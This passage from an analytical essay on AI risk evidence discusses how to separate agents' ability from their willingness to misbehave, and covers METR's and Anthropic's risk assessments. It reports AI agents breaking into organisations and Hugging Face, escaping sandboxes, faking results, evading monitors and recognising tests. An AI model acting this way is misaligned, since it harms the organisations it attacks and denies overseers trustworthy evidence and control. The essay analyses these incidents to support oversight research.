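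Suppose only a fraction w of agents are willing to use an exploit, and willingness has nothing to do with ability. Then 0.9w of capable agents and 0.6w of incapable ones use the easy exploit. If an agent uses it, w cancels out and the estimate is still 39%, but if the agent doesn't, the estimate depends heavily on w.

| Share of agents willing to exploit | Estimate after no easy exploit | Estimate after no hard exploit |
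|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 18% |
| Half | 25% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 29.9% | 29.9% |

If every agent is willing to use exploits, one that doesn't use an easy exploit probably couldn't find it, and the estimate of its ability falls from 30% to 10%. The estimate barely changes if only one in 100 agents is willing. A low attack rate under a production scaffold is therefore almost no evidence about ability.

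In practice, willingness and ability may be linked. OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent, which may have made it both more skilled and more inclined to keep going after the permitted methods failed. If more capable agents are also more willing to cheat, an exploit raises the estimate of ability by more than these numbers show.

Part of the hundredfold drop could still reflect ability if the production scaffold gives the model fewer tools. One way to check would be to keep the production scaffold and tell the agent to attack. If it succeeded as often as it did in the research set-up, the whole drop would be due to willingness. The university test suggests this explanation, since models that refused to attack inside Claude Code carried out the same job inside ARTEMIS.

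The finding is good news for OpenAI's customers, but how good depends on the starting rate. A hundredfold drop from 50% would leave 5,000 attacks in a million runs under similar conditions, and a drop from 1% would leave 100. The drop does not protect anyone from a criminal who runs an open model and chooses its instructions.

The same distinction helps in judging the wider debate over the Hugging Face attack. Breakthrough Journal plays down the danger partly because every prominent incident occurred in tests designed to push models to their limits, often without the usual safeguards. That is mainly a point about propensity. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, is far more worried in the lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempt by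 AI to seize power would, and that the agents mainly lacked the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles to overcome. Those are also matters of propensity, so an agent that acquired them would not need to become any better at hacking to repeat what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

### Reading restraint

In the earlier calculation, a clean year multiplied the odds that an agent is trustworthy by 1/(1 − c), where c is the chance that an agent inclined to misuse its position would have done so and left a trace. If the agent could not have succeeded, c is close to zero, so a clean year is almost no evidence that it is trustworthy.

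Failed attempts complicate this because they also leave traces. One agent's failed attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure set off an alert. A year with no sign of even a failed attempt is therefore some evidence that a weak agent is trustworthy, provided that a badly disposed one would have tried anyway. Suppose a badly disposed weak agent has a 10% chance of trying during the year, and staff would notice half of such attempts. Then c is 0.05, and a clean year raises the odds of trustworthiness by about 5%. If a stronger agent sees more openings and has a 60% chance of trying, c is 0.3 and the odds rise by about 43%.

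These numbers are also illustrative, and the trend may not continue. An even stronger agent might try more often but leave fewer traces, and c would fall again. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed Mythos 5's break-in. Restraint may be most informative in agents that are capable enough that they might try but could not do so unnoticed.

AISI's July tests, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines, come close to that case. Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of 43 runs, which is evidence of restraint because the model had an open internet connection and had shown elsewhere that it could break into a real company. But some of those 34 runs may have gone well enough that the agent had no reason to stray.

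Even so, a short test could have missed the problem. If each run had a 9 in 43 chance of going out of scope, five runs would all have stayed in scope about 31% of the time, and ten runs about 10% of the time. A tester who stopped after five could have reported no out-of-scope behavior in a model that later tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

A developer also learns little from many runs if none of them includes the right temptation. Anthropic says its testing before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave so badly. The company had never given its models a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. For that kind of misconduct, c had been close to zero, however many other tests the model passed.

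### METR's assessments of AI companies

Developers use their own agents to write code and run experiments, which gives the agents legitimate access to valuable production systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses what such agents might do at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, focusing on rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. In a later progress report, METR (2026) summarised its conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

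METR judged ability by setting eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, and by considering what AI had publicly achieved, rather than relying on cheating. To judge whether agents would attempt harm, it collected incidents and rated each by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user wanted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 such incidents, including sandbox escapes and faked results. Treating them mainly as evidence of propensity makes sense, since many took little skill.

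METR also gave weight to notable absences of evidence, which is reasonable only if someone would have noticed the events had they happened. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation in January, but Anthropic did not find that case until August. When METR published its report in May, such break-ins appeared not to have happened partly because people had not searched enough for them.

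In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Others concern the models' values and the company's safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to training in good behaviour, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

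This is consistent with the break-ins of the same summer, because causing a catastrophe requires much more than getting into a company. OpenAI's agents left behind a recoverable record of thousands of actions at Hugging Face, which shut them out within days. An agent can be capable of endangering the dental company but not of causing a catastrophe before someone stops it.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

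If limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, the models' good behaviour is weak evidence that they are trustworthy. For the most serious kinds of harm, c has been small because the models could not have done much. A company in this position is fairly safe for now, but it is not building a record it can rely on once its models become more capable, because each new model has to be shown to be trustworthy in situations where it could do real damage.

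This reassurance may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. If the estimate is right, a safety margin that would once have lasted a year now lasts about six months.

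Hacking ability has also improved since July. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November judgement that both models reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which is above High. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. More capable models have more chances to misbehave, which should make their restraint more informative, but a model that recognises a test may hold back for that reason alone.

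METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents and ask, among other things, whether the agent would have gone further under different conditions. According to The Decoder, METR also wants those researchers to be able to run the models themselves and recreate similar situations. They could then give a capable agent an opportunity it might take, repeat the test many times and record what the agent does. A company can't safely run such tests on its live systems.
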